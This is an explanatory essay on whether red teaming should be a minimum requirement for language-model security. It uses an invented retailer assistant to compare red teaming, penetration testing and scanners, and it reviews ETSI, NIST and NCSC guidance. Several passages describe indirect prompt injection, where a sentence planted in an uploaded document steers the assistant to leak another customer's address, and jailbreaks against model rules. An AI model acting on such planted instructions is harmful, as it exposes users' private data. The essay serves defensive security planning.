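# Red teaming as a minimum requirement for language model security

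## What red teaming a language model means

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, or the product built on it, with permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The practice spread quickly after chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, and many security practitioners now call it the minimum an organisation must do before deploying a language model.

Suppose an online furniture retailer wants a customer assistant and pays an AI company for access to a language model, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. The retailer's engineers add standing instructions (be polite, discuss only orders and returns), a search function that retrieves passages from the returns policy and from documents customers upload, and a tool that looks up account records. The application is the model together with these additions, the permissions, and the ordinary software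 that connects the parts. The distinction matters for security because the model alone can only produce text, but the application has access to account records and can disclose another customer's home address.

The AI company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer, which the European standards body ETSI calls a "system operator". ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines a developer as anyone responsible for creating or adapting a model "and/or system", and it allows one organisation to hold both roles. A retailer that retrains the model on its own chat logs is also a developer, and one that only builds the assistant around the model arguably is too. The two parties can fix different problems. The retailer can restrict what the lookup tool returns, but it cannot change how the AI company trained the model. The AI company can retrain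 the model but has never seen the retailer's account database.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Conventional software keeps commands apart from data. A database separates instructions from the values customers type into a form, and a browser separates page markup from text. The vendor Respan explains in a guide to application security that a language model instead receives the deployer's instructions, the customer's message, retrieved documents and tool output as one stream of tokens (fragments of text), with no enforced boundary between them. Any passage in the stream can therefore act as an instruction.

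Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, exploits this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes direct from indirect injection in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* profile for generative AI (2024). In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In an indirect one, the attacker plants it in material that the application is likely to retrieve. With the retailer's assistant, that could be a "proof of purchase" containing a sentence meant for the model. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise open claims, the search function retrieves the document, and the model acts on the planted sentence with the permissions of the employee's session. NIST notes that security researchers have already used indirect injection to steal proprietary data and run malicious code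 remotely.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. Jailbreaking can take little skill. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, cites a 92-participant experiment in which users without specialist training jailbroke models. It also recounts that when each of the large technology companies released a new model, people publicly demonstrated its failures within hours.

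People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the two attacks tend to harm different people. The user normally carries out a jailbreak, and the result is bad text, such as abuse that appears in a screenshot under the retailer's logo. In an indirect injection, the user is more likely to be the victim, and the attack can trigger an action or leak information. Attackers also combine the two, since a jailbroken model may be easier to steer towards the lookup tool.

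### What other tests can and cannot find

Organisations already buy several kinds of security test, and suppliers sell some of them under the name of red teaming.

| Test | What happens | What it can find in the retailer's assistant | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software searches automatically for known flaws | Outdated components, malware in a model file, weakness to stored attacks | New attacks, and flaws peculiar to this application |
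| Penetration test | Testers try to exploit software or infrastructure within a fixed scope and time | An account lookup that returns any record to any caller | Manipulation through language, if the scope stops at the ordinary software |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of prompts goes in and a scoring rule grades the answers | How this model compares with others on known problems | Anything outside the set, including the retailer's own tools and documents |
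| Red teaming | People or tools act as adversaries with a goal, such as obtaining another customer's address | New attacks, and chains of small weaknesses that together reach the goal | How often a failure occurs in normal use, and whatever the team did not think of |

"Scanning" refers to two different kinds of product. Some scanners inspect the model file. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says these are meant to keep malware out of the buyer's environment, and it leaves the model's behaviour under attack to red teaming. Other scanners send a running model a stored collection of attacks. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a free one called garak, which reports on more than 120 categories of vulnerability, according to NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*.

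NVIDIA points out that low marks on a security benchmark reveal weaknesses, but full marks do not show that a model is secure, because a developer can patch the model against the published prompts or use them in training. The same caution should apply to any scanner that replays known attacks. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, compare conventional evaluation to running existing software tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. NVIDIA combines the two methods. Once a person has found an exploit, the company stores it in its scanner, garak, and tries it on other models.

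A red team can prove that a failure is possible by producing it once, but two weeks without a success proves little about whether the assistant is secure. NVIDIA says explicitly that red teaming aims to explore, not to measure security. A red team alone therefore cannot give a board a number for how secure the assistant is.

Penetration testing is the hardest to separate from red teaming, because a single attack can combine the flaws that each looks for. If the retailer's lookup tool fails to check whose record it is fetching, a penetration tester would probably find the flaw, but prompt specialists might miss it. They would find instead that a planted sentence can make the model request somebody else's record. An attacker needs both flaws to get the address. Verma and colleagues therefore argue that a red team has to test the entire application, including its retrieval systems, filters and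 tools, and not just the model.

### Where the practice came from, and why definitions differ

The term "red team" comes from the US military. According to Verma and colleagues, in Cold War simulations of the 1960s a red team played the Soviet adversary while a blue team defended and repaired the gaps. Computer security had adopted the idea by the late 1990s, and airport security followed. Red teaming of language models came last and began largely as a grassroots movement. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone who could write a sentence could attack a model, and people shared their results on Twitter and Reddit. Formal red teams for language models barely existed when Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023. Their job titles ranged from distinguished engineer and penetration tester to artist and "inventory at a weed farm".

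Traditional security firms have stayed closer to the military sense of red teaming than AI companies have, and use a red team exercise to test the defenders. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, says that a penetration test finds exploitable holes, while red teaming shows how well an organisation detects, contains and responds to a realistic attack. By that standard, much of what AI companies call red teaming is closer to penetration testing, because it doesn't measure how the defenders perform. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that red teaming as security professionals understand it is not adequate for AI, and that there is little clarity about what to test, how, or when. A retailer that orders "a red team exercise" without further detail could easily pay for a test of its security staff's alertness that barely tests the assistant.

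The best-known official definition of AI red-teaming comes from US President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, testers frequently work under controlled conditions and with the system's developers, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of the testing. Its examples of flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) counts eight mentions of red-teaming in the order.

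President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and a later order, in the Federal Register (2025), told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under it. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still repeats the first sentence of the rescinded order's definition word for word. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, which the agency wrote to carry out that order, paraphrases the definition and now lists inaccurate outputs first among the examples. The profile classifies red teaming as "structured public feedback", along with focus groups and field tests, and accepts exercises conducted by ordinary members of the public or led by generative AI.

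Both definitions are loose enough to worry a security buyer. The examples are mostly about unwelcome outputs, and neither definition mentions stolen data or misused tools, although the order defined "AI system" broadly enough to include the retailer's whole application. A team could spend two weeks trying to make the assistant say rude things, never test the account lookup, and still accurately call the work red teaming under the government's definition.

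NVIDIA's definition is more useful here because it divides red teaming into two kinds. NVIDIA defines red teaming of large language models (LLMs) as systematic testing to identify "vulnerabilities and behaviors that pose threats or risks to the systems" that run or use the models. Security red teaming covers attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it needs people with a security background. Content-based red teaming covers outputs that break an explicit or implied rule about how the model should behave, and it needs lawyers, ethicists or other specialists to judge the consequences. If the retailer's assistant leaks an address, that is a security finding, whereas promising a refund that the returns policy rules out is a content finding. The two kinds overlap a little, because NVIDIA lists jailbreaking among the content techniques, yet a jailbreak of an assistant that can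 issue refunds is plainly a security matter.

Others deliberately combine security testing with safety testing. The analyst firm Forrester, in *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, describes combining offensive security with evaluation for bias, toxicity and reputational harm. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on application security, includes security, safety and robustness in the red teaming manual listed on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page. A combined exercise may be sensible, but a buyer who cares about security should ask how much of the time was spent on security.

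Definitions also differ on whether red teaming can be automated. Inie and colleagues concluded from their interviews that it is a manual activity, and NVIDIA lists that among its defining characteristics. But the interviews covered what enthusiasts, largely people active in online jailbreaking forums, were doing in one winter, so they are a poor basis for deciding what counts as red teaming today. NVIDIA's formal definition omits the word "manual", and NIST allows for AI-led exercises.

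Red teaming can be defined as an authorised, goal-directed attack on a system by people or tools acting as adversaries to find weaknesses. Laws and standards tend to use a wider term, adversarial testing, for any test with hostile inputs. Running a stored list of known jailbreaks against a model is adversarial testing. The test becomes red teaming when a person or program pursues a goal and adapts after a failed attempt.

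### Three meanings of "minimum requirement"

Calling red teaming a minimum requirement can mean that the law requires it, that a standard includes it in a baseline, or that an organisation should spend its security money on it first. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A legislature or regulator creates a legal duty to red team, and breaking it has consequences whether or not red teaming would have found anything. Anyone can check whether an organisation has this duty by reading the law.

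A baseline in a standard is a list of things an organisation has to do before it can claim to conform. It generally isn't binding until a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Within the standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Under ETSI's AI standard, system operators "shall" test before deployment and "should" use independent security testers. The retailer can therefore meet the testing requirement by having its own engineers test the assistant, although this doesn't follow the recommendation, but it does not conform if nobody tests the assistant.

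The claim about spending is that the first pound or dollar buys more security when spent on red teaming than on anything else. This claim is different because no statute or standard can make it true.

Writers can easily slide from one meaning to another, especially when they have something to sell. NIST's generative AI profile offers "suggested actions" for voluntary use, but Mindgard, a company that sells AI red teaming, writes in a guide that the profile "strongly recommends" the practice. *You can't firewall a conversation*, an opinion piece in TechRadar, goes further. It reads the EU AI Act as calling for adversarial testing of high-risk and general-purpose AI systems, and concludes that purpose-built red teaming must now count as a core component of AI security. This replaces "adversarial testing" with the narrower term "purpose-built red teaming", and turns a duty on certain systems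 into a priority for everybody.

Red teaming can also be necessary without being the first step. IBM, which sells this kind of testing, calls it a necessary step but "not the only step" in *Evolving red teaming for AI environments*. XBOW, which sells AI-driven penetration tests, recommends that many teams run them before red teaming. OWASP, which has less of a commercial stake, advises on its *AI Red Teaming* page starting with an inventory of every AI system in operation and an assessment of each system's risk. For example, the retailer's warehouse team might have set up a second assistant last spring that nobody in security has heard of, so the red team would not know to test it.

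## The argument for red teaming first, and the case for starting elsewhere

Most of the published case for spending the first security money on red teaming comes from people who sell AI security, and they rarely set it out step by step. Julie Peterson, a product marketing manager at the vendor TrojAI, comes closest in a post for the Cloud Security Alliance. Donnchadh Casey, a vice-president at the security company F5, argues along the same lines in TechRadar, and the technology news site VentureBeat ran a similar article in June 2025. Between them they rely on four premises:

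1. Existing security tools do not see attacks written in ordinary language.
2. The developer's tests do not cover the deployer's data, tools and permissions.
3. Nobody can rank defences before knowing where the weaknesses are.
4. Faults cost less to fix when someone finds them early.

If all four premises are true, an organisation that spends its money elsewhere first is guessing. The premises could still be true even though all three writers gain if readers agree. TrojAI sells AI security, F5 sells a red teaming product, and the VentureBeat writer uses his article to advertise a conference session he is hosting on red teaming.

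### How well the premises hold up

Existing tools do miss most of these attacks. A web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, can recognise the odd punctuation of many database attacks, but a request for another customer's address is just an English sentence. Filters designed for language models don't solve this problem either. In a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can endlessly reword them. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares such filters to web application firewalls, which it considers at best a safety net for known attacks.

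But a defence can stop an attack without interpreting its wording, as Casey's own examples show. In a breach at Asana, a maker of work-management software, a logic flaw that Casey calls a classic bug exposed one organisation's data to others. At Lenovo, prompt injection changed a chatbot's role, and the systems behind the chatbot carried out its requests without checking whether it was authorised to make them. A penetration tester or a careful code reviewer could plausibly have found either flaw without writing a prompt.

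Palo Alto Networks concluded from its own survey that the attack surface "hasn't moved far" from cloud infrastructure, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and told companies to make identity management a top priority. The company sells cloud security, so this advice serves its commercial interests, just as Casey's advice serves F5's.

The premise about the developer's tests is the strongest of the four. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues at the US bank Capital One write in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) that the ways to attack a language model depend on the type of system, its infrastructure, its access privileges and the conversation so far. The AI company that supplies the furniture retailer knows almost none of this about the retailer's assistant.

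Results for a single model can also vary widely between uses. Another VentureBeat article reports attack campaigns that used a platform from the AI security company Gray Swan against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When the model worked in a coding environment, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. When it operated a computer with extended reasoning, none succeeded, even after 200 attempts. The retailer could not predict from either number how attacks on its account lookup would fare. An article on banking chatbots in Corporate Compliance Insights similarly attributes problems to how the technology was integrated, rather than to isolated flaws in the models.

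Somebody has to examine the deployed application, but they don't necessarily have to attack it. Peterson describes a common mistake of giving an AI system more privileges than the person using it has. An engineer can find this mistake by reading a list of permissions.

The claim that nobody can rank defences before a test is partly right. Casey describes a global bank with more than 50 planned uses of AI that could not release any of them because it could not prove to its internal auditors that they were safe. Red teaming showed the bank where data could leak and how people could abuse prompts. This is a believable use of a red team, although the account comes from a vendor and does not name the customer. The version of the TechRadar piece on F5's site adds that the bank used F5's tools for both the testing and the controls that followed.

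The retailer can rank what to protect without running a test. David C suggests judging the danger of prompt injection by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools, and by that measure the account lookup ranks above rude replies. Choosing between two filters on paper is much harder. VentureBeat describes an October 2025 paper in which researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapted after each failure. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. If the retailer picked a filter from the suppliers' figures, it would be choosing more or less at random.

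The premise that faults are cheaper to fix when caught early has the weakest evidence. VentureBeat's June 2025 article says that catching vulnerabilities early reduces future costs, but gives no figures. The wider software industry does quote figures, often crediting them to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", as the security vendor Synopsys does in *Cost to fix bugs during each SDLC phase* (SDLC is the software development life cycle). In one popular version, a fault that costs one unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online page, traces the citation to a set of IBM course notes from 1981. The newsletter Computer Things says that the IBM study does not exist.

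Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late repairs did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. All the projects used one development method, which the employer of two of the authors promotes, and the study was not about security faults or AI. The older evidence that the authors collected is mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that repairs after delivery on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early repairs, but did not supply the raw data. At one NASA centre, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

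Peterson argues more specifically that fixing a flaw in a trained model can mean rebuilding the model from scratch. That matters to the AI company, but the retailer would more often change a permission or rewrite an instruction, and neither fix obviously gets more expensive with time. A late discovery can still be expensive because an attacker may find the flaw first, but that cost is damage from the attack rather than the price of the repair. If fixing flaws early really is cheaper, the cheapest time is before anyone has built the assistant. At that point a red team has nothing to attack, and the engineers can only think through the design on paper.

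### The case for starting elsewhere

People who would start elsewhere point out that an organisation can assume prompt injection works without paying anyone to prove it. David C doubts that engineers will ever fully make up for the model's missing boundary between instructions and data, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.

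OpenAI has a commercial reason to sound confident, yet it wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to VentureBeat, participants in a challenge involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and broke every model. If the retailer hires a red team and learns that a sentence in an uploaded document can steer its assistant, it has paid for a finding it could have written down on the first day.

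The retailer can immediately limit what a misled assistant can reach. David C passes on a simple rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a customer's "proof of purchase", the retailer's assistant could then look up only that customer's record. If the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool. His steps for reducing the risk are awareness, secure design, techniques that make injection harder, and monitoring. He does not include testing, and the NCSC is a government body with no product to sell.

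Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to technology buyers, predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weaknesses in access control and prompt injection. The prediction comes from a press release about growth in the AI security market, so it deserves some caution, but it is another reason to start with permissions.

The argument for an inventory is that permissions help only on systems that somebody knows about. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three unencrypted databases, with no password, from the chatbots and voice agents of Sears Home Services. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. A red team could have typed prompts into the Sears chatbot for months without finding these databases. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark* (2026),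 67% of chief information security officers (CISOs) had limited visibility into their organisation's AI systems. Pentera sells security testing, which this finding does not especially promote.

Even HiddenLayer (2024), a company that sells AI security, recommends first finding out where the organisation already uses AI, then doing a risk assessment and a threat model, then securing data, and only then attacking the models. Testers use the threat model to decide which goals are worth pursuing. Without one, the retailer's red team might spend its fortnight trying to get rude replies from the model.

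Organisations may also be unable to act on the results of red teaming. Many lack the expertise to assess, prioritise and fix faults specific to language models, according to ITPro's *Cyber professionals call for a 'strategic pause' on AI adoption*. Casey partly agrees, saying that fixes stall unless engineers know the conditions that triggered the failure. Pentera found that 78% of enterprises pay for AI security out of existing security budgets and only 1% have a dedicated one, so money spent on a report that nobody can use might otherwise have paid for an engineer to narrow the model's permissions.

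Advocates of testing first reasonably reply that a control can look right on paper and fail in use. Suppose the retailer's engineers restrict the lookup tool to the signed-in customer's record, but the feature that summarises claims runs under an old shared account that can read everything. The permissions document looks fine, but the planted sentence still works. OpenAI says in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that automated red teaming lets it find and patch working exploits against its web browser before attackers use them. HackerOne, which sells security testing, reports that organisations with wider testing coverage were less likely to report attacks, although those organisations may be more careful in general.

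The reply shows that somebody has to test the controls at some point, but not that a red team should do it, or do it first. An engineer can test the lookup tool by signing in as one customer and asking for another's record through every feature that uses the tool. That takes perhaps an afternoon, but the test is incomplete if nobody remembers the claims feature. A red team is more useful for finding the routes that nobody remembered.

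### A worked example

The following example is invented, and none of its numbers comes from data. It estimates what a red team exercise saves the retailer in a year:

Yearly loss averted = chance of an exploitable fault × share detected × share fixed × chance of attack × loss

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a retailer's language model assistant has an exploitable fault, and a 10% chance that someone attacks it during the year. A successful attack costs $2 million. Without testing or other changes, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $120,000 a year. A red team exercise costs $40,000. If the team detects half the faults and the retailer fixes half of those, the exercise reduces the expected loss by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $30,000, which is $10,000 less than the exercise costs.

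If the team instead detects 90% of the faults and the retailer fixes all of those, the exercise averts $108,000. Better testers account for only part of the improvement, because the weaker team's exercise would also avert $60,000 and pay for itself if the retailer fixed everything that team found.

Alternatively, the retailer narrows the assistant's permissions so that a successful attack costs 80% less. This reduces the expected loss by $96,000, to $24,000, without any test. The better exercise could then avert $21,600, barely half its price.

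| What the retailer does | Loss averted in a year | Gain after paying for any red team |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker exercise | $30,000 | -$10,000 |
| Better exercise | $108,000 | $68,000 |
| Narrower permissions | $96,000 | $96,000, less the cost of the change |
| Narrower permissions, then the better exercise | $117,600 | $77,600, less the cost of the change |

Reversing the order would not change the total. If the better exercise came first, it would avert $108,000 and the narrower permissions another $9,600, again totaling $117,600. But whichever measure comes first removes most of the loss and makes the other look like poor value, so the retailer should start with the measure that removes the most loss for its price. With these numbers, narrowing the permissions is the better first step if the change costs less than $28,000.

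This reasoning accepts the 80% figure without testing it, which is what the advocates object to. If the retailer sees more than about a one in five chance that something like the old shared account made the change fail completely, the better exercise is worth its $40,000 after all. A cheap check of the permissions could lower that chance before the retailer pays for the exercise.

The formula also leaves out the cost of repairs, which would reduce the net benefit of testing. It counts only one year of protection from each repair, which understates the benefit if repairs last longer. If they lasted two years, even the weaker exercise would avert $60,000 in losses, although any change to the model or its tools could bring the fault back.

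### Where the advocates' numbers come from

A real organisation would need estimates of the chance of attack and the size of the loss. Advocates of red teaming offer figures that look suitable for both.

VentureBeat gives one example of the loss, reporting that a financial services firm released a customer-facing language model without adversarial testing. The model leaked internal FAQ content within weeks, and "remediation cost $3 million and triggered regulatory scrutiny". The article does not name the firm or say who supplied the story, so its origin can't be traced. Three million dollars is also surprisingly high for leaked FAQs, and without knowing what the firm paid for, we can't tell whether testing would have prevented the expense. The figure should not be used to calculate the loss.

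On the likelihood of attack, VentureBeat's June 2025 article says that adversarial attacks on models have already hit 77% of enterprises, and that 41% of those attacks used prompt injection and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). It names no source for either figure, but an earlier VentureBeat article, *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising*, attributes a 77% figure to HiddenLayer and a 41% figure to Gartner. These are probably the same figures.

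HiddenLayer's 77% is the share of 150 surveyed IT security and data science leaders who said their companies had identified breaches to their AI in the past year. Those companies had an average of 1,689 AI models in production, so most were presumably not chatbots. HiddenLayer, which sells protection against such breaches, also ran the 2026 edition, a survey of 250 people (HiddenLayer, 2026).

VentureBeat presented Gartner's 41% as a share of attacks, but it was a share of organisations. Gartner (2022) surveyed 699 people at organisations that used AI or planned to, and 41% of the organisations had at some time had a known AI privacy breach or security incident. Of the organisations with an incident, 60% reported that someone inside had compromised data. The respondents can't have been reporting attacks under the name "prompt injection", because Gartner did the survey between October and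 December 2021 and, according to David C., the term only dates from 2022.

Casey writes in TechRadar that 75% of CISOs report AI security incidents, 91% have detected attempted attacks on their AI infrastructure, and 94% are now prioritising tests of their AI systems. F5's own version of the article, credited to a product marketing manager and a solutions engineer, repeats all three percentages. Neither version names a survey, so the origin of the figures is unknown. The 94% figure also seems inconsistent with *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, from IANS, which sells research and advice to security leaders. In that report, 71% of CISOs had not tested their AI systems at all. The two figures could both be true if "prioritising" means intending to test.

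Surveys with a named source give very different estimates of how common attacks are. Channel Dive reports the highest, from Palo Alto Networks' survey. HackerOne's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t* gives a lower estimate, and Gartner (2025), which asked a much narrower question, gives the lowest.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported for the past year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
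| Palo Alto Networks, in Channel Dive | 2,800 executives and security practitioners | At least one attack on an AI system | 99% |
| HackerOne | Organisations using AI | AI-related attacks or vulnerabilities | 84% |
| HiddenLayer | 150 IT security and data science leaders | Breaches to their AI | 77% |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders | An attack on an AI application through its prompt | 32% |

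Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. HackerOne counts vulnerabilities together with attacks, so a company whose own testers found a bug could be part of the 84%. An attack in the Palo Alto Networks survey may have done no harm. The retailer needs a much narrower figure for its calculation, the chance that somebody exploits this particular fault and causes the $2 million loss. If the retailer used 99% instead of 10%, the weaker exercise would appear to avert $297,000 a year instead of $30,000.

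## What technical standards and official guidance say

An organisation without a trustworthy estimate of its own risk can still look up what standards bodies and government agencies expect of it. Those expectations depend on the exact wording: whether a sentence uses "shall" or "should", whether it applies to the developer or the deployer, when the test must happen, and whether outsiders must do it. A supplier's one-line summary of a standard can easily omit all of these details.

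### The European baseline

ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, requires testing. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. It applies to AI models and systems meant for deployment, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build only for research.

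The ETSI standard builds on two earlier documents, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British trade association techUK. These are the guidelines for secure AI development from the UK's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, and a UK government code of practice. A sentence about end users in the standard still mentions "the voluntary Code", apparently left over from the UK code.

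The standard has 13 principles, which run from staff training to the disposal of old models. Testing is the ninth, but the order follows the life of a system and isn't a ranking. The provisions that deal with testing are these:

| Who | Verb | What they do | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | shall | Ensure that everything they release has gone through testing as part of a security assessment | 5.2.5-1 |
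| System operators | shall | Test before deployment, with support from developers | 5.2.5-2 |
| Both | should | Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills | 5.2.5-2.1 |
| Developers | should | Share their test findings with system operators | 5.2.5-3 |
| Developers | should | Check that outputs don't expose private parts of the model or its training data, or give users unintended influence | 5.2.5-4 and 5.2.5-4.1 |
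| Both | shall | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | 5.2.3-3 |
| Developers | should | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | 5.4.1-2 |

Provision 5.2.5-2 defines the furniture retailer's duty as a system operator loosely. It requires "testing", without the word "security", and sets no method, duration or pass mark. If the retailer's engineers check that the assistant quotes the returns policy correctly, they have done some testing before deployment. ETSI surely means security testing, since the whole document is about security and the next provision concerns security testers, but an assessor would have to argue that from context.

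The retailer also depends on the AI company, which has to test its model but can keep the findings to itself and still conform, because sharing them is only advised. But provision 5.1.3-2 requires that system operators be told about any threat developers cannot resolve, and that they tell their end users. Prompt injection looks like such a threat, because David C at the NCSC doubts engineers will ever fully solve it. The AI company should therefore warn the retailer about it, and the retailer should pass a version of that warning on to its customers.

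None of the testing provisions covers what to do when a test finds a problem. Under other provisions, system operators "shall" apply controls to the risks in their threat analysis, but they may consider cost and their own risk tolerance. A retailer could perhaps discover the address leak, record it and decide not to fix it.

However, ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. Hardly any application built on a language model could meet that requirement if it were read literally. ETSI concedes a page later that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply, so assessors will presumably interpret "withstand" leniently.

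The standard mostly recommends testing again after a change, rather than requiring it. If the AI company replaces the model behind the retailer's assistant, the retailer "shall" re-run evaluations on the new model, although the standard doesn't define an evaluation. If the retailer instead keeps the model and adds a tool that issues refunds, it "shall" assess the risk of the tool's permissions. It probably has to redo its threat modelling too, because provision 5.1.3-1.1 covers new settings and configuration options. Developers "should" also run a new security test after a major update, but they don't have to. Yet the refund tool is arguably the more dangerous change, since it gives an attacker a way to take money.

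The term "red teaming" does not appear in the ETSI standard. The closest defined term is "adversarial attack", which describes what a system has to withstand rather than what a tester does. ETSI also bans the word "must" from its standards except in direct quotations, so it is wrong to claim that ETSI says organisations "must" red team.

Suppliers have nevertheless connected the standard with red teaming. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* presents vulnerability management and AI red teaming together as the lesson for organisations that build or deploy AI. The vulnerability management advice has a firm basis in the standard, which requires that developers and operators "shall" publish a policy telling outsiders how to report flaws, but the red teaming advice is HackerOne's interpretation of a general duty to test. The article is more useful on when to test again. It suggests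 retesting after the introduction of new model versions, new tools and connectors (such as the refund tool), or new agentic workflows, and after major changes to guardrails or policies.

### The other duties in the same standard

A retailer that commissioned an excellent red team exercise and did nothing else would not conform. Developers and system operators also have to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them. The warehouse team's forgotten assistant would be missing from that inventory, so the retailer would be in breach even if nobody ever attacked the assistant.

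They have to analyse threats to their systems, give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and assess the risk of those permissions. The old shared account behind the claims feature would fail the permissions requirement because it can read every customer's record. The retailer has to fix the account whether or not a tester finds a way to exploit it.

Other "shall" provisions cover AI security training for staff, logs of what the system and its users do, and plans for handling and recovering from incidents. The organisation also has to test the incident plan, so a retailer with a small budget has to pay for several kinds of test.

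The standard doesn't rank these duties, but some must come before others. Under provision 5.1.2-1, an organisation has to assess security risks and ways to reduce them when deciding whether to create an AI system at all. An organisation that follows the standard from the beginning will therefore have considered threats well before it tests anything. People who would start with something other than red teaming recommend a similar order, although they may not consider the later test compulsory.

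### Where the guide to the standard puts red teaming

Red teaming does appear in TR 104 128, a guide that ETSI (2025) published for the previous version of the standard. The guide shows how four imaginary organisations might meet each provision. One runs a chatbot app on another company's model and lets people upload PDF files, so its app closely resembles the retailer's assistant. The others run a fraud detection system, a large platform that sells access to language models, and a small project that releases its model openly.

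The guide recommends choosing pre-release security tests according to the threat model. In its hypothetical example, the chatbot's owner should work through OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, a list of common risks, and concentrate on indirect prompt injection through uploaded PDFs, because the threat model identified that route. The owner should also test the ordinary software and the underlying platform.

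A second recommendation is for periodic penetration tests of AI systems and red teaming "for models". The guide applies it to the four examples as follows:

| Organisation | Attack-based testing | Independent testers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | The annual penetration test, expanded to cover language model threats such as injection through PDFs | External accredited penetration testers, with OWASP's list in scope |
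| Fraud detection | Penetration test that includes attempts to evade detection | As for the chatbot, with further items from OWASP's AI Exchange |
| Language model platform | Red team exercises on jailbreaks, bias and memorised data, with a multidisciplinary team | Reputable red team testers |
| Openly released model | Light internal red teaming, with help from outside volunteers | Red team experts from the community, and paid experts if the budget allows |

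ETSI thus assigns red teaming to organisations that supply models and penetration testing to those that build chatbots on someone else's model. On this reading, the retailer needs a penetration test with a wider scope and does not need to buy a separate red team exercise.

The division is partly a matter of labels. A penetration tester might upload a "proof of purchase" containing a planted sentence, and keep rewording the sentence until the assistant reveals another customer's address. This is red teaming, even if it is sold as a penetration test. A tester who only pastes in ten stock phrases is doing something much weaker, but could still truthfully report having tested for indirect injection. The retailer should therefore specify the goal in the contract and worry less about the name of the service.

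The division can also leave a gap in testing, because a red team that tests only the AI company's model never reaches the retailer's account lookup. If the retailer's penetration testers know little about language models, no one may test the model and the lookup together.

An annual test is also infrequent for an application that changes every few weeks. The guide partly makes up for this in its advice on testing before deployment, where the chatbot's owner automates tests that run on each new build of the software. These tests check accuracy, performance under load and resistance to the common attacks on OWASP's list. A stored list of attacks is better at catching the return of a known weakness than at finding a new one.

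Several of the guide's suggestions don't require carrying out an attack. It proposes listing every planned integration with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with all of those permissions. It also suggests asking what would happen if the assistant used the integrations in the wrong order. A specialist could probably answer both questions for the retailer's assistant in a morning. David C recommends much the same worst-case reasoning for prompt injection.

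The guide also shows why defending against the same attack can justify more spending in some settings than in others. Its example risk rating gives indirect prompt injection a "High" when an organisation uses the chatbot for recruitment and a "Low" when it uses it to summarise internal documentation, presumably because job applicants are strangers who supply their own documents and a manipulated answer would do more harm. The retailer's customers are also strangers who supply their own documents, so its assistant belongs nearer the recruitment example.

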